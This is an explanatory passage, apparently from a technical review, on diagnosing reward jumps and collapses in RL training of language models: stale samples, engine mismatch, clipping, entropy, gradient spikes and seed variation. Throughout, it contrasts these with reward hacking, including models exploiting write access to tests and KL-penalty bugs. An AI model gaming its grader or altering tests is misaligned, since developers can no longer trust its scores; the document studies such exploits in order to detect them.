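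One reason may be that the cosine is computed from raw gradients, while the optimizer applies rescaled ones. Parameters with small gradients contribute almost nothing to the cosine, but AdamW enlarges their steps. In an example from Song and colleagues, a group of parameters accounts for a millionth of the gradient noise and has a signal ten times its own noise. The updates to those parameters would be almost perfectly aligned, yet the overall cosine would be about 0.0001. Song and colleagues did not check whether this happens in the trained models.

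The two sets of results may also come from different distances above the boundary. In the runs of Xu and colleagues, a longer lag did make the collapse come earlier, from step 220 at a lag of 8 to step 150 at 16 and step 130 at 32. This fits that explanation, because in the feedback model it can happen when the drift has not yet reached its top speed. The lag was also a fixed number of updates in one study, while in the other it rose from zero to S − 1 and then started again.

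Xu and colleagues also tested alignment by intervening on it. When the cosine between the new gradient and the previous one exceeds a threshold, their method shrinks the part of the new gradient that lies along the previous one. When the cosine is very high, it skips the update. This kept training stable in four models at a lag of 16. With the method, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for uncorrected stale training and 53.8% for training on fresh samples. These results support the idea that repeated movement in one direction destabilizes training, but they are not conclusive, because shrinking and skipping updates also lowers the effective learning rate, which can prevent a collapse by itself.

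### How a few responses come to dominate

Huang and colleagues blame noise in the update where Song and Xu blame its direction. Their training method gives each response a weight w, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. This corrects for staleness in principle, but the weights can become very unequal. The effective sample size measures how many responses still count:

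effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 16 responses all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 16. If one response's weight rises to 8, the effective sample size falls to 6.7, and that response carries 35% of the total weight. If its weight rises to 50, the effective sample size falls to 1.7, and the update depends mostly on that response, which carries 77% of the total weight even if it is atypical.

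As with whole-response corrections for engine mismatch, the weights become more unequal as responses get longer. A wider gap between the old and current models has a stronger effect. If the gaps at each token are independent, doubling their typical size makes the weights as unequal as making the response four times as long.

Huang and colleagues tracked the effective sample size while training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of up to 10 updates. They capped the weights at 8, which had postponed the collapse longer than any other clipping or masking they tried. The effective sample size first declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler and the current model then spiked, and training reward and validation accuracy fell sharply. The same sequence occurred with a smaller model on GSM8K and on arithmetic puzzles.

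To prevent this, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its value with fresh samples. If the effective sample size falls from 90% of the batch to 10%, the learning rate drops to a third. They also replaced the usual baseline with one that minimizes the noise in the weighted update. With both changes, training remained stable at lags of up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training. This result fits their explanation, but here too the remedy lowers the learning rate when the model has moved far from the sampler, so it would also help if the update direction were biased.

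Repeating the Llama runs with different seeds gave evidence against noise as the cause of their collapse. If a few randomly chosen responses had caused it, the timing should have varied between seeds, but it did not vary measurably. But GRPO uses a separate ratio for each token and never multiplies the ratios over a response, so it avoids the most extreme weights. Stale samples may well ruin a run through noise under one method and through a persistent bias under another.

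### Staleness and engine mismatch as separate causes

Staleness and engine mismatch both make the sampler's probabilities differ from the training engine's, but they seem to need different remedies. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles with three seeds per method. They tested one sampler that received new weights only every 64 updates and another that ran in an 8-bit format. With the clipping rules of PPO and DAPO, training did not collapse with the stale sampler, but it did with the 8-bit one, and also when the researchers added a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights. Developers designed clipping for probability ratios that change as the model is updated, whereas rounding errors shift the ratios even without an update. The researchers made the conditions severe so that differences would appear within a few hundred updates.

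Score centering, which removes the pull toward the sampler's probabilities, had nearly the opposite pattern. It worked well on its own with the 8-bit sampler, but with the stale sampler it did best when combined with truncated or masked importance sampling. Score centering still learns from the sampler's mix of responses, which matters more when the sampler is far behind. Huang and colleagues found a similar limit on a fix for engine mismatch. In their GSM8K runs with a lag of 12, switching to FP16 delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

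Asynchronous runs usually contain both stale samples and engine mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, which introduced the bit-exact engine VeXact, also treats the two problems as distinct and suggests using VeXact to study staleness alone. Song and colleagues sampled with vLLM and trained with FSDP, so their runs had some engine mismatch. That mismatch alone can't explain why the run at S = 8 was stable and the run at S = 16 collapsed, because both used the same software and learning rate.

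If lowering the learning rate rescues a run, that does not show which problem the run had. A lower rate can bring a stale run below the boundary, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also suppressed the growth of engine mismatch in runs with no staleness.

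## What can make logged reward jump upward when no exploit has been found?

Instability usually shows up as a fall in reward. Stale samples can raise reward before a collapse, but that rise is real learning. Several other things can raise logged reward when nobody has found an exploit in the rollouts, though the evidence for them is uneven. Experiments suggest that reward can jump when a model learns the answer format, and that accuracy can rise under random rewards. Software documentation describes a KL penalty that turns into a bonus. The evidence for the effects of cut-off responses, selective batches and restarts comes mostly from arithmetic and from how the software works.

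### Rescoring saved checkpoints

The main check is whether the model changed or only the measurement. Developers can test a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the jump and one from after it on the same prompts, with the same sampler settings, length limit and grader. If the two scores match, the jump came from a change in measurement.

If the settings changed at the time of the jump, scoring each checkpoint under both the old and the new settings shows how much each contributed. Suppose logged reward rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and rescoring gave these results:

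| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The new settings raise either checkpoint's score by 0.13, while the training between the checkpoints raises it by only 0.02. With four responses to each of 512 fixed prompts, the difference between two average pass/fail scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.016 from random sampling. The 0.13 increase is therefore clear, but the 0.02 increase could be chance.

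If the later checkpoint scores higher, the model has changed, but it hasn't necessarily got better at the task, because an exploit would fool the same grader again. The rescoring environment also has to have the same weaknesses as the training environment. If Wu and Tang's models were rescored without write access to the tests, for example, they couldn't use their exploit, and the jump would look like a change in measurement.

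Checkpoints may also be too far apart. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, which documents a method similar to GRPO, lists a default of one checkpoint every 500 steps, so a run whose reward jumps at step 90 would have no checkpoint near the jump. Regrading the saved rollouts with a single version of the grader is a partial substitute, since it can reveal a change in the grader but not in the prompts or the sampler.

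### Cut-off responses and answer formats

A response that reaches the length limit before giving an answer normally scores zero. If the model is right in 60% of its finished responses and the limit cuts off 30% of responses, the mean reward is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If the limit later cuts off only 5%, the mean rises to 0.57. The real gain would probably be smaller, because long responses tend to come from harder problems. If the newly finished responses are right only 40% of the time, the mean rises to 0.52.

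A penalty for unfinished responses makes the jump larger. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end marker. With a penalty of 1, as in its example command, the same fall in cut-off responses raises the mean from 0.12 to 0.52.

This cause is easy to check in the log. When cut-off responses score zero, the success rate among finished responses is the mean reward divided by the share of responses that finished. Here, that rate is 0.60 both before the jump (0.42/0.70) and after it (0.57/0.95), whereas an exploit would normally raise it. Hugging Face's library logs the share of cut-off responses as the "clipped ratio" of completions, which is easy to confuse with the clip fraction, a measure of importance ratios.

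The share of responses cut off at the length limit can fall because someone raised the limit or because the model learned to finish sooner. Rescoring the checkpoints from before and after the jump under the same limit can distinguish the two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's performance jumped when its maximum response length doubled, which fits the first explanation.

Reward can also jump when a model learns the expected answer format. If a grader accepts only boxed answers, a correct answer outside the box scores zero. A model that solves 60% of its problems but boxes only half of its answers scores 0.30. If it learns to box 95% of them, it scores 0.57 without solving any more problems.

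*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a jump without an exploit. Qwen models already gave high probability to the correct answers on MATH-500, a standard math benchmark, but low probability to the required format. Accuracy rose sharply once training had taught them the format. Regrading the rollouts from before the jump with a lenient grader, which accepts an answer anywhere in the text, can identify this cause because many of those rollouts will contain correct answers. If the model had found an exploit, rollouts from after the jump would get full marks for wrong answers.

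### Batches that favour easy problems

In asynchronous training, short responses finish first, and they tend to come from easier problems. If half the problems are easy, with an 80% success rate, and half are hard, with a 20% success rate, a representative batch averages 0.50. If 80% of the first responses come from easy problems, the batch averages 0.68. The bias is temporary if the system eventually uses every response, because the long ones arrive later and bring the average down.

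The effect can last if the system discards some responses. Li and colleagues warn that discarding the stalest ones may disproportionately remove harder problems. Their system adjusts the discard rate to the backlog, so with 1,000 finished responses waiting and a target of 700, it aims to discard 30%. If all of those came from the hard half of the problems above, the mean reward of the rest would be 0.63 instead of 0.50. To reduce this bias, their method gives less weight to the lag from writing a long response when the model's probabilities for the text written so far have changed little.

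Filtering out whole groups of responses can also change the logged reward. Some training programs drop prompts for which all responses succeed or all fail, because those groups contribute no gradient. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists this technique, dynamic sampling, as a component of DAPO that its library does not support. If a model always fails 50% of the problems, always solves 10% and solves the remaining 40% half the time, its true mean reward is 0.30. After filtering, only the last kind remains, and the mean is 0.50. Turning the filter on mid-run would raise the logged reward by 0.20 if the software computes the average after filtering.

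The same filter can hide progress. If the model later fails only 20% of the problems on every attempt and solves 40% on every attempt, its true mean reward has doubled to 0.60, but the filtered mean is still 0.50.

These examples are calculations, not measurements from runs. Selection changes which problems are included in the logged average, while an exploit raises the score on the same problems. Logging the mean reward before any filtering and tracking the success rate on a fixed set of problems help distinguish these two causes.

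### A KL penalty that becomes a bonus

Some methods subtract the KL penalty directly from the reward:

R = r − β · K

where r is the grader's score and K is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference. The usual estimate adds up log(π/π_ref) over the sampled tokens. A true KL divergence is never negative, but this estimate can be. If β is 0.05 and K is −40 for a response, the "penalty" adds 2 to the reward, twice what a correct answer earns from a grader that gives 1.

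If the tokens come from the model π itself, the estimate is correct on average. If they come from some other distribution μ, then for a given earlier text

average of log(π/π_ref) = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π)

The estimate is negative on average when the sampler (μ) is closer to the reference than to the model in training (π). Altered sampling settings, differences between the inference and training engines, and sampling from an older copy of the model can all make μ differ from π.

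Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, as it stood in July 2024, lists two settings that cause trouble. One is top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, and the other is a minimum length, which makes the sampler ignore the end marker until the response is long enough. Suppose a minimum length is set and the model moves half of its probability to the end marker at every step, while the reference gives that marker almost none. Every other token is now half as likely as before. The sampler ignores the end marker and samples from the other tokens in the old proportions, so the text stays the same. But each token now contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, so 58 tokens bring K to about −40 and raise the reward by 2 points.

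The FAQ warns that a model may find it much easier to exploit such a bug than to learn the task. The optimizer would reinforce this behaviour much as it reinforces an exploit, but the grader's own score may not rise because the fault is in the penalty. The FAQ gives no data from an affected run, so the evidence is the library developers' warning and the arithmetic.

Hugging Face's PPO trainer still uses the log-ratio estimate of KL with β = 0.05 by default. It logs both the grader's score and the total reward after the KL penalty, and its debugging tip is that the total should keep going up. A developer who watched only the total could mistake the bonus from a negative KL estimate for progress. A flat score with a rising total and a negative KL estimate would reveal the problem. The trainer also offers a second estimator, which is never negative.

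The current RLOO trainer also includes the log-ratio estimate in the reward it trains on, again with β = 0.05. By default it samples from all tokens, which avoids the top-k problem but not engine mismatch. The documentation defines the logged reward as the sum of the reward functions alone, so a KL bonus could distort training without raising the logged reward. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss rather than the reward. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term, so a KL bonus is an unlikely cause of a jump in many current runs on mathematics and code.

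### Gains from random rewards

Accuracy can also rise when the reward is unrelated to correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average logged reward stays near 0.5 whatever the model writes, so the gain appears only in validation accuracy. With a grader that checks answers, the same process could also raise the logged reward.

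Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias in clipping. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out on average. If clipping limits changes to 20%, a token with probability 0.5 gets no further upward pushes above 0.6 and no further downward pushes below 0.4. A token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping removes only its downward pushes, once its probability has fallen to 0.72. On balance, this favours what the model already tends to write. The bias requires several updates per batch, or something else that makes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one differ from 1.

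The Qwen models often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards often failed to help other models, such as Llama3 and OLMo2. They attribute this to differences in the habits that training could amplify.

The shift to code can't easily explain the whole gain. Even if code's share of responses had reached 100%, it would have risen by only 35 percentage points. For that increase to produce a gain of 21.4 points, responses in code would have to be 61 points more accurate than the others, assuming the accuracy of each kind stayed the same.

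*Reasoning or Memorization?* accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that the model was recalling memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on newly generated calculation problems, which the model could not have memorized.

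Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, challenged the role of clipping more directly by turning it off. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with clipping. When clipping was on, it never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it ignores whether the terms are positive or negative, and a small consistent bias can outweigh larger random changes over many updates.

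Their explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. For a group of G responses with n correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 with eight correct responses and 1.75 with fourteen. In their formula, though, this loss equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied, so the argument explains why random rewards disturb strong models less, but not why those rewards improve them.

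In one of their runs, a distilled Llama model with eight billion parameters, trained on random rewards without clipping, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. But around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on synthetic problems too, so memorized benchmark answers can't be the full explanation. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training on text and one from shortly after, when training had moved to more task-focused material. Both checkpoints trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. On responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On responses written by the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and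 13.7 points. Because the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

The runs behind these averages varied widely. In the group that gained 4.5 points, a single run that rose from 13.5% to 80% accounts for 4.2 of those points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction specified the answer format, so learning to follow that format may explain part of the gain.

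The gains are well documented on some models, but *Checking the Checkers* calls their cause an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Clipping bias is only one of the proposed explanations, and it is disputed.

To tell such a gain from an exploit, developers can repeat the run with rewards assigned by coin toss. If accuracy rises about as much as before, the original grader contributed little to the gain. An exploit earns no more than any other behaviour under random rewards, so it should not spread as it does under a flawed grader. Developers should measure accuracy on problems written after the model's training data was collected, so that recalled answers can't raise it.

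### Recoveries and restarts

Logged reward can also jump because it is recovering from an earlier fall, as it did for a while in one mismatched run in the VeXact study before collapsing again. A plot that began at the low point would show only the rise. After a recovery, the model's responses should resemble those it wrote before the fall, which developers can check using a checkpoint from before the fall. An exploit would produce a new kind of response and could push reward past its earlier peak.

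Refreshing the sampler's weights infrequently can make steady learning look like a jump in logged reward, and a gradual decline look like a sudden collapse. If the model gains 0.1 percentage points per update, a refresh after 96 updates raises logged reward by almost 10 points, while validation on the current weights shows gradual improvement.

Restarting a run can change how fast the model learns. Hugging Face's library restores the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule when it resumes from a full checkpoint, according to its documentation, but a restart from the weights alone loses both. AdamW normally averages the gradient over about 10 recent steps, which partly cancels the noise. If the gradients are mostly noise, a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. The first step after a reset has no earlier gradients to average, so its size is the full learning rate, more than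 four times larger. This difference fades within a few dozen steps. Losing the schedule has a longer effect, and under a linear decay to zero, a restart at the halfway point doubles the learning rate. Either change could raise the reward or damage the model.

A restart with new software can also change how reward is measured. If the old grader wrongly rejected 5% of responses over differences in notation, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, and the new one accepts them, the curve rises by 5 points at once. The restart itself doesn't change the weights, so scoring the checkpoint it resumes from with both the old and new software isolates the software's effect.

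A jump soon after a restart may still be an exploit. A higher learning rate also makes an exploit spread faster, so the restart may have sped up one that was already spreading. In that case, rollouts from before the restart should contain early examples of it.

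## What do loss spikes, gradient spikes and entropy changes say about the cause?

When a reward curve behaves abnormally, developers usually check the loss, gradient norm, entropy and KL divergences. These can change well before the reward does, but they are less useful for finding the cause because several causes act through the same few mechanisms.

### What a spike in the loss means

GRPO's surrogate loss doesn't track performance, because it mostly reflects how far the importance ratios have moved from 1. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage A adds between −1.2A and 0 to the loss, while a token with a negative advantage adds at least 0.8|A|, with no upper limit. A large upward spike therefore comes from tokens with a negative advantage and a high ratio, or from the KL penalty if the loss includes one.

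An exploit can't cause such a spike by itself. In a group of 16, normalization keeps every advantage within ±3.87 no matter how high the exploit's reward is, so a large spike requires large ratios.

The missing limit can also harm training without a visible spike. In *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, Liu and Chen (2026) capped the ratio at 1.2 for tokens with negative advantage and added a lower limit for those with positive advantage. Qwen3-1.7B trained with these limits averaged 20.7% accuracy on three mathematics competitions, compared with 17.5% for ordinary GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts was 55.3% with the new limits, 49.7% with ordinary GRPO and 53.3% for the untrained model. The model trained with ordinary GRPO had learned, but it had also lost some of its variety. In their ablations, the cap on negative-advantage tokens mattered most.

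### How one token can dominate a batch

Extreme ratios usually come from unlikely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the variance of the ratio grows rapidly as a token's probability falls. Unlikely tokens also have larger gradients. With only two possible next tokens, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has length 0.014 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.4 for a token with probability 0.01.

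Suppose a batch has 100,000 tokens with advantages of similar size, and their gradients point in random directions. The sum of these gradients is about √100,000, or 316, times as long as a typical token's gradient. One more token has a negative advantage, and its probability is one in a million in the old calculation and one in a thousand in the new one. Its ratio is 1,000, which clipping doesn't limit because the advantage is negative. If its gradient is also five times the typical length before the ratio is applied, its contribution is 5,000 times the typical length, or about 16 times as long as the sum of all the others. A gradient norm that is normally 0.2 would jump to about 3.2.

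Many training programs limit the gradient norm to 1 by shrinking the whole gradient. This shortens the step but leaves its direction unchanged, so the single token still determines almost the entire update. The other tokens' contribution shrinks to about a third of its normal size.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) documents spikes of this kind. The researchers trained adapters with very few parameters, each of which affects every layer of the model. They used each batch for only one update, so every ratio should have been 1. But they calculated the old probabilities separately in BF16, and for unlikely tokens the logarithm of the ratio could be off by several units. An error of 7 in the logarithm gives a ratio of about 1,100.

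In a few runs, the gradient norm before clipping spiked to between 10² and 10¹¹. Training reward in one Qwen2.5-7B run fell from 0.59 to 0.01 and never recovered. Kulkarni and colleagues explain that a destabilized model soon writes responses that exceed the length limit. Every response in a group then scores zero, which leaves no signal to learn from.

A second clip, which removes the gradient of a negative-advantage token once its ratio exceeds 2, fixed this and kept the gradient norm in these runs below 5. Since the clip affects only tokens with extreme ratios, this is good evidence that those tokens caused the spikes. But the adapters were unusual, and ordinary LoRA runs never diverged. An error of several units also can't produce a norm of 10¹¹ by itself, so something else probably amplified the largest spikes.

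A normal gradient norm doesn't guarantee a sound update. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, clipping can turn the update away from the direction that fresh samples would give, even when the norm is similar.

### How the optimizer reacts

AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the usual settings, the first average covers about 10 recent steps and the second about 1,000, so the second responds more slowly when the gradient changes suddenly.

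If the gradient becomes enormously larger and keeps the same direction, each weight's step is about 3.2 times the learning rate at first and peaks at 6.6 times after a dozen steps. The weights therefore move much further than they do when gradients are mostly noise, but this movement grows far less than the gradient norm does. A few tokens may have set its direction.

After the spike, the lag has the opposite effect. A single gradient 1,000 times the normal size makes the average of squares about 1,000 times too large, so later steps are about 32 times too small. Step size then takes roughly 1,400 steps to double, and reward could stay flat in the meantime. Clipping the gradient norm before the AdamW update largely prevents this. With a limit of five times the normal norm, one spike raises the average of squares by about 2%.

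### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

In an entropy collapse, the model puts so much probability on one token at each step that its responses are nearly alike. An entropy explosion is the opposite: the probability spreads across many tokens until the text turns into gibberish.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calculates which updates raise entropy and which lower it. It compares the sampled token's probability with C, the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, and counts the token as likely if its probability is above C. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, C is 0.46, so only the first is likely. Rewarding the 0.1 token takes probability from the 0.6 token. Most of it goes to the 0.1 token, but a little goes to the 0.3 token, which wasn't sampled. The distribution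 becomes flatter, so entropy rises. Punishing the 0.1 token makes the distribution sharper and lowers entropy.

To test the calculation, they trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics problems using only one kind of token at a time.

| Tokens used for training | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, positive advantage | Fell | Stable, but levelled off early |
| Unlikely, positive advantage | Rose | Collapsed as the text became random |
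| Likely, negative advantage | Rose | Collapsed as the text became random |
| Unlikely, negative advantage | Fell | Often improved early, then collapsed as the text became repetitive or generic |

Training collapsed in some runs as entropy rose and in others as it fell. Runs where reward rises while the responses become more alike are the easiest to mistake for reward hacking.

The same calculation explains why tightening the clipping when entropy rises can make the problem worse. Clipping mainly removes unlikely tokens, because their ratios vary most, and penalizing those tokens keeps entropy down. In another experiment, on questions that required searching, YSS and colleagues tightened the clipping of negative-advantage tokens, and training still collapsed.

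An entropy explosion lowers reward because garbled responses contain fewer correct answers. It can also get worse on its own. *LongCat-Next* found that once unlikely tokens entered the training data, training raised their probability further, especially in long responses. After an entropy collapse, reward can plateau at any level, because groups of identical responses contribute no gradient.

Falling entropy can also be healthy, because a model becomes more certain as it masters a task. And a model can fail while its entropy stays steady. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose reasoning stayed varied for each prompt but no longer depended on the prompt, which the paper calls template collapse. The test for this is whether each piece of reasoning is more likely after its own prompt than after any other prompt in the batch. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't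 depend on the prompt would pass only 1.6% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. An exploit that works on every prompt might also lower these measures, so they would not distinguish it from template collapse.

*RAGEN-2* also found that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) contributed about the same gradient whether or not a prompt's responses differed in reward. The gradient norm can therefore look normal even when the model is learning almost nothing about the task.

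### Falling likelihood in Search-R1

Search-R1 trains a model to answer questions by querying a search engine over several turns. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used it to train four Qwen2.5 models with three or seven billion parameters. With GRPO, reward dropped to zero within 300 steps in all four.

Deng and colleagues tracked a quantity that standard logs omit, the likelihood that the model gives to correct responses. It should rise, because training rewards those responses, but it went through three phases:

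1. It barely changed at first, while reward rose.
2. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined slowly. Reward kept rising and the gradient norm was stable.
3. After about step 120 it fell sharply, the gradient norm surged, and reward began to drop.

This is called Lazy Likelihood Displacement, and the proposed explanation is that punishing incorrect responses also makes similar correct ones less likely. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect responses opened with a search that found the same documents as a correct response's search. If the two openings have identical wording, the reward for one and the punishment for the other offset each other. But if the wording is only similar and the incorrect response is unlikely, its gradient is larger and can outweigh the reward for the correct one. The model then becomes less confident, so its next responses are less likely and their gradients are larger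 still.

To test this, Deng and colleagues applied a single update for each of up to 50 questions to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at different stages of training. Between steps 120 and 140, the update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the questions. This is direct evidence that the updates themselves were harmful, although the sample is small.

Deng and colleagues then added a penalty for any drop in the likelihood of responses with zero or positive advantage. A weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and one 20 times stronger prevented it. But the penalty also limits how far the model moves, so it could help even if the collapse had another cause. They argue that engine mismatch doesn't explain why PPO stays comparatively stable in this kind of training. Repeating the GRPO runs with matched engines would test more directly whether the mismatch causes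 the collapse.

Entropy rose sharply before the collapse, but response length and the share of valid searches hardly changed, so tracking either would have given no warning. The falling likelihood is also a reason to doubt that the model had found an exploit, because reinforcing an exploit should make the rewarded responses more likely.

### Gradient spikes in RAGEN

*RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports a different sequence of warning signs. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three small tasks: Bandit (choosing between options with noisy payoffs), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Frozen Lake (crossing a grid where moves have random results). Runs often improved and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model's reasoning was varied at first but later repeated the same phrases, a failure the paper calls the Echo Trap.

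The table shows when each signal changed. The reward figures are for PPO, and the study lists the gradient spikes by task only.

| Task | Standard deviation of reward | Mean reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Dropped at step 40 | Collapsed at step 90 | Spiked at step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaked at step 120 | Spiked at step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapsed near step 10 | Collapsed near step 10 | Spiked at step 110 |

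The standard deviation gave about 50 steps' warning in two tasks and none in Sokoban. If the spikes come from the same PPO runs, the gradient norm gave no warning, because it spiked when reward fell or later. In these runs, a spike looks more like a late symptom than the start of the trouble. Wang and colleagues treat a spike as the point after which recovery is unlikely.

They also tried training only on the prompts whose rewards varied most. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. This fits the idea that groups with nearly equal rewards add mostly noise, although the filter also changes which problems the model trains on.

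*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, attributes the Echo Trap to pass/fail rewards, which are the same whether the model succeeds by luck or by good reasoning, and calls the result reward hacking. That may fit the early spread of shortcuts, which a working optimizer would reinforce, but it doesn't explain the later gradient spikes, and the same run can contain both reward hacking and training instability.

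### A practitioner's dashboard

Verma recommends watching five panels and choosing thresholds before the run starts.

| Panel | Warning sign | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Steady slide from about 0.4 towards 0.05 | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps |
| Mean reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation falls towards zero | None |
| KL divergence to the reference | Sudden spike | About 0.5 |
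| Gradient norm | Spikes | Limit of 1.0 |
| Format errors | Rising share of responses that the software can't parse | None |

According to Verma, most failed runs show signs on these panels 30 to 100 steps before reward visibly breaks. Verma says a KL spike is often a sign of either reward hacking or instability, so it is a reason to inspect the run but doesn't establish the cause.

In Verma's catalogue of failures, different causes produce overlapping signs. In one kind of reward hacking, the model writes repetitive nonsense while reward stays level or rises and KL climbs, typically between steps 50 and 150. KL also spikes in an entropy collapse, typically between steps 20 and 50. A learning rate that stays at its peak can cause a sudden collapse between steps 80 and 200, after a long stable period in which entropy falls. Timing therefore can't distinguish these causes.

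Reward can rise while evaluation scores fall even if the model hasn't found an exploit. Verma lists another possible cause, formatting prompts differently in training and evaluation. The more specific sign of this mismatch is many format errors in evaluation and none in training. Training can also fail at the first step, with an invalid loss and a gradient norm of around a million. Verma traces this failure to using GRPO's clipping limit of 0.2 with GSPO, which needs a limit of about 0.0003 to 0.0004.

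The dashboard reflects one author's experience on one or a few GPUs, and Verma calls the thresholds starting points. An alert for low entropy would have missed the Search-R1 collapse, where entropy rose. The standard deviation of the reward also falls when training succeeds. With pass/fail rewards, it falls from 0.5 at a 50% pass rate to 0.10 at 99%, whether the model has mastered the task or found an exploit.

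### Which signals point to which cause

In the table below, "measured" means someone recorded the signal in runs that also had evidence for the cause, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the mechanism. Two entries for the learning rate come from Zhang and colleagues, whose runs also had engine mismatch. The two-behaviour calculation implies that the gradient peaks when half the responses use an exploit, which should produce a broad hump rather than a spike.

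The most useful signal is the KL divergence between the sampler and the current model, because the three kinds of instability raise it and reward hacking should not. The sampler's probabilities must come from the inference engine, because using only the training engine's probabilities leaves out the mismatch between the two engines. Effective sample size and the cosine between successive gradients can add evidence that stale samples are the cause, although the cosine is also high in some healthy runs.

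| Signal | Exploit | Engine mismatch | Staleness | Learning rate too high | Ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | No large spike (inferred) | Upward spikes (inferred) | Upward spikes (inferred) | Upward spikes (inferred) | Partly: a spike suggests instability, but not which kind |
| Gradient norm | Broad hump during the jump (inferred) | Surges (measured) | Surges (inferred) | Rises (measured, with mismatch present) | Yes |
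| Entropy | Falls (inferred) | Rises in some runs, falls in others (measured) | Rises or falls (inferred) | Falls before a late collapse (measured by Verma) | Yes |
| KL to the reference | Rises (measured by Verma) | Rises (inferred) | Rises (inferred) | Rises (inferred) | Yes |
| KL between sampler and current model | Little change (inferred) | Rises (measured) | Rises (measured) | Rises (inferred) | Partly: a rise suggests instability, but not which kind |
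| Gap between the engines under the same weights | Little change (inferred) | Large or growing (measured) | Little change (inferred) | Grows (measured, with mismatch present) | Partly: a high learning rate can widen an existing gap |
| Clip fraction | Little change (inferred) | From under 1% to about 45% (measured) | From zero to about 1% (measured) | Rises (inferred) | Yes |
| Standard deviation of reward within groups | Falls as reward nears its maximum (inferred) | Falls as reward nears zero (inferred) | Falls as reward nears zero (inferred) | Falls as reward nears zero (inferred) | Yes: it also falls when the model masters the task |

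## What do repeated runs with different seeds show?

When the logged signals are ambiguous, developers can run the training again with a different seed, but whether the problem recurs doesn't reliably show if it was instability or reward hacking. Some collapses recur at about the same point in training, and some exploits don't reappear even though the flaw in the grader is still there.

### What a seed controls

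A seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" choices. *WinDOM* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to locate items on a computer screen. The seed selects 8,000 prompts from a larger pool, sets their order and determines the random draws that pick each token of a rollout. All three runs started from the same weights. If a run trains newly added LoRA weights, the seed can also set some of their initial values.

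Fixing the seed does not make a run repeatable, because rounding still varies with the load on the inference engine and, in asynchronous training, the order in which responses finish depends on timing. Comparing two runs with the same seed would measure this leftover randomness, which is mixed with the effect of the seed when the seeds differ.

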